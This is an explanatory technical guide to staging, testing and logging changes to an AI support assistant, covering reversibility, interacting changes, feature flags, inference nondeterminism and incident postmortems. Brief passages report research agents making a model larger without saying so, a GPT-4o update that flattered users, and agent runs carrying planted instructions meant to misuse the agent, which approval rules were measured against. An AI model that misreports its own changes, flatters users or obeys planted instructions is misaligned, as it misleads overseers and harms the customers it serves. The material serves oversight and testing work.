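The company can delay an action to leave time to cancel it. If it sends each refund a day after the assistant approves it, it can stop any wrong payment it discovers within that day. But every customer with a valid claim waits a day longer, and the delay helps little when errors are discovered late. If the assistant makes wrong refunds at a steady rate and nobody notices for ten days, a one-day delay saves only the last tenth of the money.

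Human approval works even when nobody has noticed a general fault, provided the reviewer recognises the individual mistake. It also helps a company meet the EU's requirement that decisions made in some live tests be reversible. Checking every refund took one employee during the 1% canary, but a full release would require 10,000 checks a day and more than 60 employees. The company could instead require approval only for large refunds and set a daily limit on the total of the rest, which would let some small mistakes through but cap the loss.

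Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often approval rules would interrupt an agent by applying the rules to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the runs contained planted instructions meant to misuse the agent. The strictest of their main rules would have paused the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. It would also have required approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, and only 119 of the 770 successful harmless runs would have finished without a pause. A rule that required approval only for severe actions would have needed 1,087 approvals but caught only 9 of the 29 attacks. Nobody approved or refused anything in this exercise, and people who see that many requests may start to approve them without reading.

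The company can undo some of a test's effects if it saves earlier copies of the assistant's memory and labels each note with the prompt version in use when it was written. After a fault, it can remove the notes written under the new prompt and keep everything else. The copies take up storage, and they contain personal details that customers may have asked the company to delete.

If the company can't restore what an action changed, it can compensate by taking another action that offsets the first, such as cancelling an order. Databases have used this idea since the 1980s under the name "saga". *POLAR* (2026) describes two agent systems built on similar principles. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure, while STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions for a separate agent to undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action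 as irreversible if no compensation exists or if its cost is prohibitive. A $20 refund that has reached a customer's bank may count as irreversible, because recovering it could cost more than the refund itself.

Few public reports of such recoveries describe full success. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examined 50 systems for running AI agents, mostly coding agents or general-purpose platforms, and found 128 reports of recovery attempts in real use, of which only 19 described a full recovery. Rollback fully succeeded in 1 of 15 reports, and none of the coding-agent products offered actions to compensate for outside effects. People are more likely to write about a failed recovery than a smooth one, so the true success rate is probably higher. Even so, the support company should practise restoring the assistant's memory on test accounts before relying on it for real customers.

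## Tracing a result to one change when several ship together

Suppose the support company releases the new system prompt, a new model and a revised refund tool in the same week, and complaints rise from 2.0% to 2.3%. That 0.3-point rise combines seven unknowns: the separate effect of each change and the joint effects of each pair and of all three. A public holiday in the same week would add an eighth. All three changes may have raised complaints slightly, or the new model may have lowered them by 0.4 points while the prompt raised them by 0.7.

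An A/B test that gives half the customers all three changes removes the holiday's effect, but it still measures only their combined effect. That is enough if the company can only keep everything or withdraw everything. But the company may discard a better model because of a bad prompt. OpenAI, for instance, combined several changes in the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, and withdrew them all together.

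### When two changes interact

Suppose the old refund tool shows customers a form that lists the conditions. The revised tool passes the conditions to the assistant, which explains them in plain words, and customers prefer this. The new prompt asks for short answers, which customers also like. But when the assistant has both, it leaves the conditions out to save space. The complaint rates might then look like this:

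| | Old refund tool | Revised refund tool |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 2.0% (Y₀₀) | 1.8% (Y₀₁) |
| New prompt | 1.9% (Y₁₀) | 2.4% (Y₁₁) |

The interaction is the difference between the actual result of both changes and the result of simply adding up their separate effects:

interaction = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀ = 2.4 − 1.9 − 1.8 + 2.0 = 0.7 percentage points

If the effects had been additive, the rate with both changes would have been 1.7%. A company that tested each change against the current product would adopt both and get 800 extra complaints a day.

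Running the two A/B tests at the same time doesn't necessarily reveal the problem. If a share q of customers has the revised tool, the prompt's test measures an average over customers with and without it:

measured effect of the prompt = −0.1 + 0.7q percentage points

The prompt seems to lower complaints by 0.09 points when 1% of customers have the revised tool, but to raise them by 0.25 points when half have it. Two staged rollouts can therefore both pass their early stages and cause problems only as they expand to more customers.

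LinkedIn found a milder interaction when it tested new content for a page and a redesign of the same page. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) reports that, in the ordinary analysis, the redesign raised the share of visitors who took the desired action by 26.2%. That figure was an average over all the versions of the content being tested, so it didn't describe anything the company could launch. With the old content in place, the redesign raised the share by 48.6%. The best new content alone raised it by 62.3%, and the two changes together raised it by 96.0%. The changes partly duplicated each other, but launching both was still the best choice. LinkedIn published these figures on a transformed scale, so their order is more reliable than their size.

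Whether two changes appear to interact can also depend on whether their separate effects are added or multiplied. *interaction effects in online experimentation* (2023) multiplies them, so changes that raise a metric by 5% and 10% alone should raise it by 15.5% together if they don't interact. The choice makes little difference when effects are small. In the refund example, multiplying predicts a complaint rate of 1.71% instead of 1.70%.

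### How many users it takes to detect an interaction

With N conversations split equally between two versions, the estimated difference between them has variance 2σ²/(N/2), or 4σ²/N. An interaction estimate combines four averages, each based on N/4 conversations, so its variance is 4σ²/(N/4), or 16σ²/N. Its standard error is twice as large, so detecting an interaction of the same size as a main effect takes four times as many conversations.

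Interactions are often smaller than main effects. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, assumes that an interaction is half the size, which multiplies the requirement by another four. Gelman's post calls this an assumption about typical applications, and a large interaction needs far fewer users. For the support assistant, with all traffic in the test, the numbers are:

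| What the company wants to detect | Conversations in total | Time |
|---|---|---|
| An average effect of 0.1 points | 628,000 | 3 days |
| An interaction of 0.1 points | 2.5 million | 13 days |
| An interaction of 0.05 points | 10 million | 50 days |
| The interaction of 0.7 points in the example | 51,000 | 6 hours |

A dangerous interaction can show up within a day if somebody compares all four combinations, not just the two averages. Failing to detect a small interaction is weak evidence that there isn't one, because a test with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. If the test does detect one that size, its estimate will be more than three times too high on average.

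Each added flag doubles the number of combinations, so k flags have 2ᵏ. With ten flags there are 1,024, and each combination would get about 195 of the support assistant's daily conversations, with about four complaints. The company can still measure the average effect of every flag, because each conversation counts in all ten comparisons, but it can't check every combination. Even testing only the 45 possible pairs at 5% significance would produce about two false alarms.

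### A flag for each change

A feature flag is a setting that turns one change on or off for chosen users without a new software release. If the prompt, the model and the refund tool each have their own flag, the company can assign customers to each change separately.

To assign a version, the software usually combines the customer's ID with the flag's name and converts the result into a random-looking number from 0 to 999. Customers with numbers below 500 get the new version. The same ID and flag name always give the same number, so customers keep their version and the company doesn't have to store a list. A different flag name gives an unrelated number, so customers with the new prompt and customers with the old one will have nearly the same mix of refund tools. To go from 10% to 50%, the company raises the threshold from 100 to 500, and nobody who already has the new version loses it.

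An assignment must also stay the same throughout a conversation or task. Suppose an agent has spent two hours sorting out a disputed order when an engineer widens the refund test. If the agent switches tools halfway, its result belongs to neither arm, and it may fail because the new tool expects data in another format. The software should read the flags when the task starts and save their values with it. A kill switch is an exception because it must take effect at once.

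Each conversation's record should list every active flag, including other teams' flags, and show which changes the customer encountered. A customer who has the revised refund tool but asks only about a parcel never encounters that change. An engineer who sees complaints rise can then sort them by any flag, even one that seemed irrelevant when the test began.

Some changes can't be turned on for one customer and off for another. New serving software, for example, affects every request that a machine handles. Google tests changes to its basic systems by turning them on for whole machines, typically 1% of the fleet, and comparing these with a control group of machines. The comparison also includes effects on all the programs that share a machine.

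### Running tests in layers

If no customer may be in more than one test, ten simultaneous tests get 10% of the traffic each, and a test that would take three days with all the traffic takes a month. *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* (Tang, Agarwal, O'Brien and Meyer, 2010) describes Google's solution, which many other companies have since adopted. Google groups its tests into layers. Tests in the same layer divide the customers among them, and each layer assigns customers independently of the others. A customer can therefore be in one test per layer, and every layer can use all the traffic.

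Changes that might clash belong in the same layer. Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* gives the example of one test that turns an advertisement's text red and another that turns its background red. Customers who got both could not read the advertisement. Keeping such tests apart reduces their statistical power, because each has fewer users.

Layers prevent only the clashes that somebody foresees. The support company might reasonably put prompts and models in one layer, help-page search in another and the refund tool in a third. This setup would not prevent the interaction in the example, because the prompt and the tool are in different layers.

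Hosseini's method looks for such interactions afterwards. It sorts users by which tests they encountered. At LinkedIn, 58.5% encountered the tests of both the new content and the redesign, 32.3% only the redesign test and 9.1% only the content test. Within each group, the method compares users who had the versions the company might launch with users who had the old ones. It then averages the differences, weighting each by the size of its group.

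This works only if one test doesn't affect who enters another. In a pair of LinkedIn notification tests, 21% of the users who got the first change also entered the second test, compared with 4% of the first test's control group. The support company would have the same problem if its new prompt led the assistant to offer refunds more often. LinkedIn checks for this automatically, and in its audit of some 50 analyses, the check raised an alarm in about 4%.

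The method has also corrected some wrong attributions. In LinkedIn's standard reports, three machine-learning models shared equal credit for an improvement, but the joint analysis showed that one was the main cause. In another case, two experiments seemed to be doing harm, but most of it came from a platform migration running at the same time. Hosseini developed the tool, so these cases are presumably among its successes.

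### How often changes interact

Interactions seem to be rare in ordinary software. Microsoft checked every pair of A/B tests that ran on a chosen day in four major products, each with hundreds of tests a day on millions of users. It found no interactions in three products, and in the fourth it found them in 1 of every 50,000 combinations of a test pair and a measure. None of them made a change significantly helpful in one group of the paired test and significantly harmful in the other. The analysis could have missed small interactions, such as an effect of 10% in one group and 11% in the other, but these would rarely affect a decision to launch.

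Interactions can matter more when the changes are large and closely related. *Synthesizing Evidence* (2025) uses data from a short-video platform that changed its recommendations on three main pages at once. An earlier analysis had found interactions among the three tests, which is to be expected because the pages compete for the same users' time.

Changes to a language model's instructions probably interact more often than changes to a website, because the model reads all its instructions together. Nubank's card-delivery agent needed an extra instruction with GPT-5 that it had not needed with GPT-4.1, so the instruction's effect depended on the model. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-review. On questions that required combining facts, the small model Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.233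 over ten runs with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components.

The same component could help one model and hurt another. In single runs, adding self-review to the tools-only setup lowered the 8B model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised the 70B model's from 0.369 to 0.441. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the choice of components made almost no difference. Single runs are noisy, and the 8B model's tools-only score was 0.284 in this run but 0.233 on average. Still, the reversal is a good reason to repeat an old test after switching models.

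Liu's results also give some support to testing components separately. A formula that added up the separate effects of the five components explained 87% of the variation in results for combinations not used to fit it. Including all the pairwise interactions reduced this to 75%, because 32 results were too few to estimate so many interactions reliably.

### Ablations and holdback groups

If the changes are already in use, the company can run an ablation, which removes one change at a time and leaves the rest in place. For k changes this takes k + 1 configurations, instead of the 2ᵏ needed to test every combination, and the company can often run them offline.

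Removing a whole component and nothing else is difficult. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) removed the planning component by taking out the planning instructions, the reminders, the planning tool and the plan that the software kept inserting into the model's context. Everything else stayed the same. The model could still plan in its own reasoning, so the comparison measured the value of that planning system, not of planning in general.

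An ablation measures a component's effect when all the others are present. In the refund example, removing the new prompt lowers complaints from 2.4% to 1.8%, and removing the revised tool lowers them to 1.9%. These reductions add up to 1.1 points, but the two changes together raised complaints by only 0.4 points. An ablation can also understate a component's importance. If both the prompt and a help page warn customers about a fee, removing either one may make no difference, but removing both would be a serious mistake.

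Shapley values divide the total effect among the changes. A change's value is its average effect across every order in which the company could have added the changes. In the example, adding the prompt first lowers complaints by 0.1 points and adding it second raises them by 0.6, so its Shapley value is +0.25. The tool's is +0.15, and the two add up to the full 0.4. Liu calculated that tools had by far the highest value of the five components for the 8B model, while the value of planning was slightly negative. Shapley values don't show which combination to launch. In the example, both changes raise complaints on average, but the revised tool with the old prompt has the lowest complaint rate.

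A holdback group measures the combined effect of many releases. The company might keep a random 5% of customers on the old version for three months while everyone else gets each release. Comparing the two groups shows the total effect of the quarter's releases, including any interactions between them. With 10,000 conversations a day in the holdback group, the company could detect a total effect of 0.1 points in about 17 days. However, those customers miss the improvements, and the engineers have to keep the old version working. If the total is disappointing, the company still needs separate flags or ablations to find out why.

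### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's investigation of the complaints about Claude Code shows how confusing several faults can be, even when they come from unrelated changes. The company had already had to disentangle three overlapping bugs in 2025. In 2026, the three changes were these:

| Change | Released | Undone | Users affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Those on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
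| Earlier reasoning deleted from idle sessions | March 26 | April 10 | Those on the same models who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| Answers limited in length by the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | Those on Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 |

The first change deliberately lowered the default effort from high to medium. High effort sometimes made the model think for so long that the program seemed frozen, and in internal tests medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. But users found the results less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting more visible, but most people kept the new default, and the company eventually reversed the change.

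The second change contained a bug. Anthropic caches the text of a recent session so that it doesn't have to process it again with every message, but the cached copy is gone after an hour without activity. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained that resuming a very long session could then use up a large part of a user's allowance. To reduce this usage, the software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned. Instead it deleted reasoning at every later turn, so the model kept working but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The deletions also prevented the cache from working properly, which Anthropic thinks explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast.

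The third change came out on the same day as Opus 4.7, so users who noticed worse code could easily have blamed the new model.

Only the first two changes overlapped, from March 26 to April 7, and none of the three was active between April 10 and 16. But each affected different people on a different schedule, so the complaints seemed to describe a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March. At first it had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems.

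Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug harder to find. One involved message queuing and ran only for employees. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. This was an interaction as defined above, because the effect of one change depended on whether another was active. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. A record of all active flags might have shortened the search by showing that the failures were concentrated in sessions without the display change.

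Outsiders could tell that something had changed but could hardly separate the causes. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from studying code first to editing it straight away. InfoQ notes that her findings fit the three causes, though Anthropic's account does not confirm all of them.

In the ablation that exposed the problem with the length limit, the 3% drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which is strong evidence that the limit caused the drop rather than the new model. Anthropic says the limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it in a simpler prompt might not have revealed the problem.

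Anthropic's new rules apply to several stages of a release:

- More employees will use exactly the version that the public has.
- Every change to Claude Code's system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, with ablations to measure the effect of each line.
- Changes meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that might make the model less capable will have a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout.
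- The company's automated code reviewer will see more of the surrounding code. With enough of it, Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug in a later trial, while Opus 4.6 did not.

These rules would probably have caught the length limit. But the list doesn't include random comparison groups, and without them a gradual rollout is still a series of before-and-after comparisons. For the deletion bug, the best test would have compared sessions resumed after an hour, with and without the change, because the damage might have been too small to notice in an average over all sessions.

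### Testing many changes as a bundle

Some companies deliberately test many changes together. Wu and Hsieh (2026), in *Closing the Auto-Research Loop*, describe how AI agents improved the model that ranks accommodation in searches at the travel company Trip.com. A version designed by people raised an offline score by 0.118, and the agents' additions raised it by another 0.083. Trip.com then A/B tested the new model together with many other changes, so Wu and Hsieh make no claim about its separate effect on customers. They call this "an industry reality rather than an omission". Each change has to pass an offline test, and the live test checks the whole bundle.

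The sample-size rule gives them a good argument for bundling changes. They say that an offline gain of 0.1 has usually led to a rise of about 0.1% in bookings. If 5% of searches end in a booking and the rise is relative, detecting it would take about 300 million searches per arm. Ten such changes together would raise bookings by about 1%, which would take only 3 million searches per arm to detect. Separate flags would also be expensive, because the agents changed the structure and training of a single model. Testing every combination of four such changes would mean training and running 16 models.

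When changes are tested together, good ones can hide a bad one. If nine changes raise bookings by 0.1% each and a tenth lowers them by 0.4%, together they still raise bookings by 0.5%, and the company adopts the harmful change too.

The offline results cannot fully replace a live test of each change. They come from single training runs, and the gain from one step, 0.002, was within the noise. The agents also sometimes improved the score by mistake, for example by making the model larger without saying so, and such a gain would be credited to the wrong idea. The order of the steps mattered too. Combining five records of a customer's behaviour into one long sequence at first gave a score of 0.068, below the human design's 0.118. The score rose to 0.159 after the agents reduced the learning rate, which controls how far the model changes at each training update. Attributing gains step by step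 would credit this one to the learning rate, although it may have depended on the new sequence.

Bundling is therefore reasonable for many tiny changes to one model, but the argument is much weaker for the support company. It can easily switch its prompt and refund tool separately, and the effects it cares about are large enough to measure. A compromise is to test a bundle first and divide it only if the result is bad. If one of eight changes is responsible, switching off half of the remaining candidates in each test finds it in three more tests. If two changes do harm only together, as in the refund example, both halves will look harmless once they are separated, which suggests that the changes interact.

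### When one arm affects the other

Flags can isolate the effect of a change only if users in one arm don't influence those in the other, which isn't the case on a social network. In *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments*, Trencséni (2026) simulated networks of up to a billion users who post more when their friends do.

Suppose a new feature directly leads each user to write Δ extra posts, everyone has about the same number of friends, and one more post from each friend makes a user write r more. After a full launch, each user's increase x satisfies

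x = Δ + rx, so x = Δ/(1 − r)

During an A/B test, users in both arms see their friends' extra posts and respond equally. This response cancels out of the comparison, so the test measures only Δ, which is 1 − r times the real effect. If r is 0.9, the test misses nine-tenths of the effect. Running the test longer or on a larger share of users doesn't correct this.

Assigning each group of friends to the same arm reduces the error. If a share φ of friendships is within groups, the test measures about (1 − r)/(1 − rφ) of the full effect. With r at 0.5 and φ at 0.8, that is 83%. But there are fewer groups than users, so chance differences between the arms are larger. In the simulations, grouping barely helped when friendships were random, and very large groups made the error worse in networks with a few extremely popular users.

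The problem is more severe for features that people adopt because their friends have, such as a group chat. Once adoption spreads through the control group, both groups use the feature and the test shows almost no effect. Trencséni suggests running the test with different shares of users given the feature. If the measured difference shrinks as the share grows, the feature is probably spreading to the control group. These results come from simulated networks, and the right value of r is hard to estimate for a real product.

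Support customers rarely influence each other directly, but they share human staff. Suppose the new prompt raises the share of conversations that need a human from 10% to 12%. With half the customers on the new prompt, the overall share is 11%, and everyone waits longer. The extra complaints about waiting appear in both arms of the A/B test, so the difference between the arms doesn't include them. After a full launch, the share rises to 12% and the queue gets longer again. To detect this effect, the company would have to track waiting time for all customers as well as the difference between the arms.

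### Old flags

Each flag leaves two versions of some code in the product, and somebody has to remove one of them when the test ends. Twenty forgotten flags have more than a million combinations of settings, nearly all untested.

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after reusing an old flag. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how it happened. In 2003 Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the code that told Power Peg to stop once it had filled a customer's order, and nobody retested it. In July 2012 Knight replaced Power Peg with code for a new trading programme that used the same flag, but a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, which still had Power Peg.

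When the programme began on August 1, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

Knight had installed the code in stages over several days, but this didn't reveal the fault, which appeared only when live orders carried the flag. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but they were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Engineers then attempted a rollback by removing the new code from the seven working servers. Orders with the flag were still arriving, so this activated Power Peg on those servers too.

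According to the SEC, a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The support company can reduce this risk by giving each flag an owner and an expiry date, deleting the losing version after a test, and never reusing a flag's name. It should also confirm that every server has the same code before turning a flag on, and turn the flag off before removing the code it controls.

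## Why a live failure is hard to reproduce and what must be logged

On Monday evening a support assistant promises a customer a refund that company policy forbids. On Tuesday morning an engineer sends the same message to the same version of the assistant, with the same flag settings, and gets a correct answer. Without a record of the assistant's full input on Monday, the engineer can't tell whether the failure was a rare accident or something changed overnight.

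### The random choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score for every possible token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. If this customer's message leads to a false promise 2% of the time, a single rerun has a 2% chance of showing it, and the engineer would need 149 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 2 cents a conversation, that costs only about $3, but a person or an automated judge has to check 149 answers.

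A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same answer. At higher temperatures, a fixed seed, the number that starts the random draws, should do the same. In practice neither guarantees identical answers. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) sent short prompts repeatedly with deterministic settings. The older model GPT-4o mini gave distinct outputs about a quarter of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B about a tenth of the time.

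### Rounding and server load

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traced the remaining variation to rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, rounds that to 1,000, adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4 and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010.

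A model adds up long lists of numbers for every token it writes, and the order depends on how busy the server is:

1. The server processes several customers' requests together, as a batch. The more customers are writing at that moment, the larger the batch.
2. With a large batch, each core of the chip can take a whole list and add it from start to finish.
3. With a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software splits each list among several cores and then adds their partial sums. The sum a + b + c + d becomes (a + b) + (c + d).
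4. The two orders round differently, so the scores differ slightly. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the difference can change which one comes out on top.

The same request can get different answers from a live server because the server processes it together with other customers' requests, and the size of the batch can change the result. Thinking Machines found that multiplying one row alone gave a different result from multiplying it as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. When they repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the results were identical to the last bit, which is evidence against the common explanation that the chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would therefore give exactly the same answers, but customers can't control what other customers send.

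The researchers asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the researchers made the software add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

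Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are true, but a near tie between "may" and "will" in a sentence about a refund would matter a good deal. One changed token also affects everything after it, because the model generates each token based on the ones before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated 512-token answers to 350 requests, first one at a time and then under load. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most differed again almost immediately.

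### What exact repetition costs

The fix slows the server because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch size. In Thinking Machines' test, the open-source serving program vLLM took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers with a small model. With the fix, it took 55 seconds, or 42 seconds after some optimization.

vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, have since added deterministic modes. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode cost 24% to 36% of throughput. It also slows every request in the batch, including those that don't need it. In one test the server produced 931 tokens a second for 11 ordinary requests. When a single one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the rate fell to 415.

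Their own method, LLM-42, generates text at full speed, then checks the chosen requests by recomputing their latest tokens in groups of fixed size, so that the numbers are always added in the same order. If a token differs, it goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no rollback. At 12 requests a second, with 2% of them needing repeatable answers, the median response took 2.21 seconds instead of 2.15. That would be a small delay for the support company. But the company would have to choose the 2% beforehand, because a rerun can reliably reproduce Monday's conversation only if the server was already using this mode for it on Monday.

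*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the batch size constant instead. The system processes each prompt by itself, then pads every batch with dummy entries to a fixed size, such as 256. On three large models, this gave 15% to 324% more throughput than vLLM's deterministic mode, which had reduced throughput by up to 74%. The method suits large offline jobs that keep the batch nearly full. With one active request and more than 64 places to fill, it was slower than vLLM's deterministic mode, so a support service that gets few requests at night would gain little.

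The deterministic modes are also not always deterministic. Servers may read a long prompt in chunks of varying size or reuse work saved from an earlier request, and either can change the order in which numbers are added. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared models' scores bit by bit under such changes. On Llama 3.1 8B, the scores from vLLM's mode matched every time. On Gemma 3 4B, all four tested configurations of the vLLM and SGLang modes produced mismatches in every kind of test, and vLLM's scores matched in none of 90 comparisons between chunk sizes. Scores from Vosti, their own serving program, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and a machine-checked proof covers its scheduling and arithmetic. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode but more slowly than SGLang's. A company should test such a mode on its own model before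 relying on it.

### Hardware, versions and dates

Even a perfect deterministic mode makes output repeatable on only one setup. Zhao and colleagues exclude other kinds of chip, other versions of the low-level software and other number formats from their guarantee, because each can change the arithmetic. Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics chips and Google's TPUs. A company that rents a model usually doesn't know which of the provider's machines handled its customer's request.

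The provider may also change the model or the software beneath it without notice. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists silent model updates, replaced low-level software and batching among the reasons commercial models vary. Renting a fixed, dated version of the model removes part of the problem. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) cites OpenAI's assurance that it makes no changes that affect such a version's outputs. Given the rounding effects, this can hardly mean that the outputs are identical.

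Some systems insert the current date into the system prompt, where the user doesn't see it. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that this date affects models' results in evaluations, and that repeated runs gave identical outputs when the researchers held the date fixed. An engineer who reruns Monday's request on Tuesday may therefore be sending a different prompt without knowing it.

### Memory, tools and the customer

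For a support assistant, the larger changes probably happen outside the model. By Tuesday morning, a colleague may have corrected the help page on refunds. The parcel-tracking tool may now report that the parcel was delivered, when on Monday it reported it lost. The assistant's memory may also hold a false note from the failed conversation. Each of these changes alters the text the model receives, and even a small change to that text can easily affect the reply more than any rounding error.

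Failures are even harder to reproduce when an agent chooses its own tools, because it can reach the same decision by different routes. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, ran agents repeatedly on invented financial cases. On 50 data problems, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, a trade with a negative price, the agent decided to quarantine the record in all three runs. In one of those runs it also called the tool that escalates a case to a human, which a comparison of the final decisions alone would not have shown.

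Such percentages depend on the number of runs. An agent that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time will give the same answer in all three of three runs 73% of the time, but in all eight of eight runs only 43% of the time. Khatchadourian ran some models three times and others eight, so the figures for the two groups aren't directly comparable.

If a rerun gives a different first answer, it can't continue to the second turn, because the customer's next message fits only the answer they saw. Shadow tests have the same problem.

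### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

Between August and early September 2025, three bugs made Claude's answers worse for some users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how hard they were to reproduce.

The first was a routing error. From August 5, the system sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, a feature that Anthropic had not yet released. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread traffic over its servers increased the error, which affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted requests was much smaller on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

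The routing was also "sticky", so once a user's request had reached a wrong server, the follow-up messages tended to go there too. Some people got repeated bad answers while others saw nothing wrong. An engineer who retried a reported request in a new session in mid-August would have had less than a 1% chance of reaching a wrong server. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished releasing the fix to its own products on September 16.

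The second bug came from a faulty configuration that Anthropic installed on its TPU servers on August 25. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

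The third bug was in a compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPUs. In December 2024 Anthropic had noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The software calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some of the steps to 32 bits for speed. The most probable token could then differ between the two formats, and that token could be dropped. Anthropic added a workaround. In late August 2025 it released a rewrite that handled the rounding properly, and removed the workaround as no longer necessary.

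But the workaround had also masked a second bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for certain batch sizes and model configurations this method returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after user reports consistent with the bug. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution. It then switched to the exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

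Anthropic had the usual checks: benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and canary releases. It says the evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Each bug also caused different symptoms on different platforms, at different rates, so the reports looked like random decline. The company had no clear way to connect the reports to particular changes. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody at first suspected the traffic change made that day. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

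The account doesn't explain why the canaries in particular missed the bugs, but the bugs suggest some reasons. The routing error was small at first, and a different change made it worse three weeks later, long after a canary for the original change would have ended. The compiler fault occurred only at particular batch sizes, which a canary might seldom reach.

A fault that affects few requests is also hard to see in an average. Suppose the support company's system misroutes 0.8% of conversations, or 1,600 a day, and the misrouting doubles their complaint rate to 4%. The overall rate rises from 2.0% to 2.016%. By the sample-size rule, an A/B test would need about four months of the company's entire traffic to detect that increase. But if the log records which server handled each conversation, the company can count complaints by server. The misrouted conversations would produce about 64 complaints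 on the first day instead of the expected 32, far more than chance would explain.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, tests for unexpected characters, and better tools for investigating users' reports. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live systems, which is the measure most likely to catch a routing error, because a test on separate machines never passes through the faulty router.

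### What to log

A context log is a record of everything that shaped an answer. The table lists what the support company would need.

| Field | Failure it helps to explain |
|---|---|
| Time, conversation number, test arm and all active flags | A fault that appears only with one combination of changes |
| Model version requested, and version reported by the provider | A silent model update |
| Temperature, seed and other settings actually sent | An answer that came from an unlikely random draw |
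| The complete text the model received, including date, memory and retrieved passages | An outdated help page, a wrong note in memory or a truncated conversation |
| Server, type of chip, software version and batch size | Misrouting, or a compiler fault that depends on load |
| Every tool call with its arguments, result, errors and retries | A wrong parcel status, or a refund for the wrong order |
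| Policy checks and human approvals, with the version of the policy | A forbidden refund that a check should have stopped |
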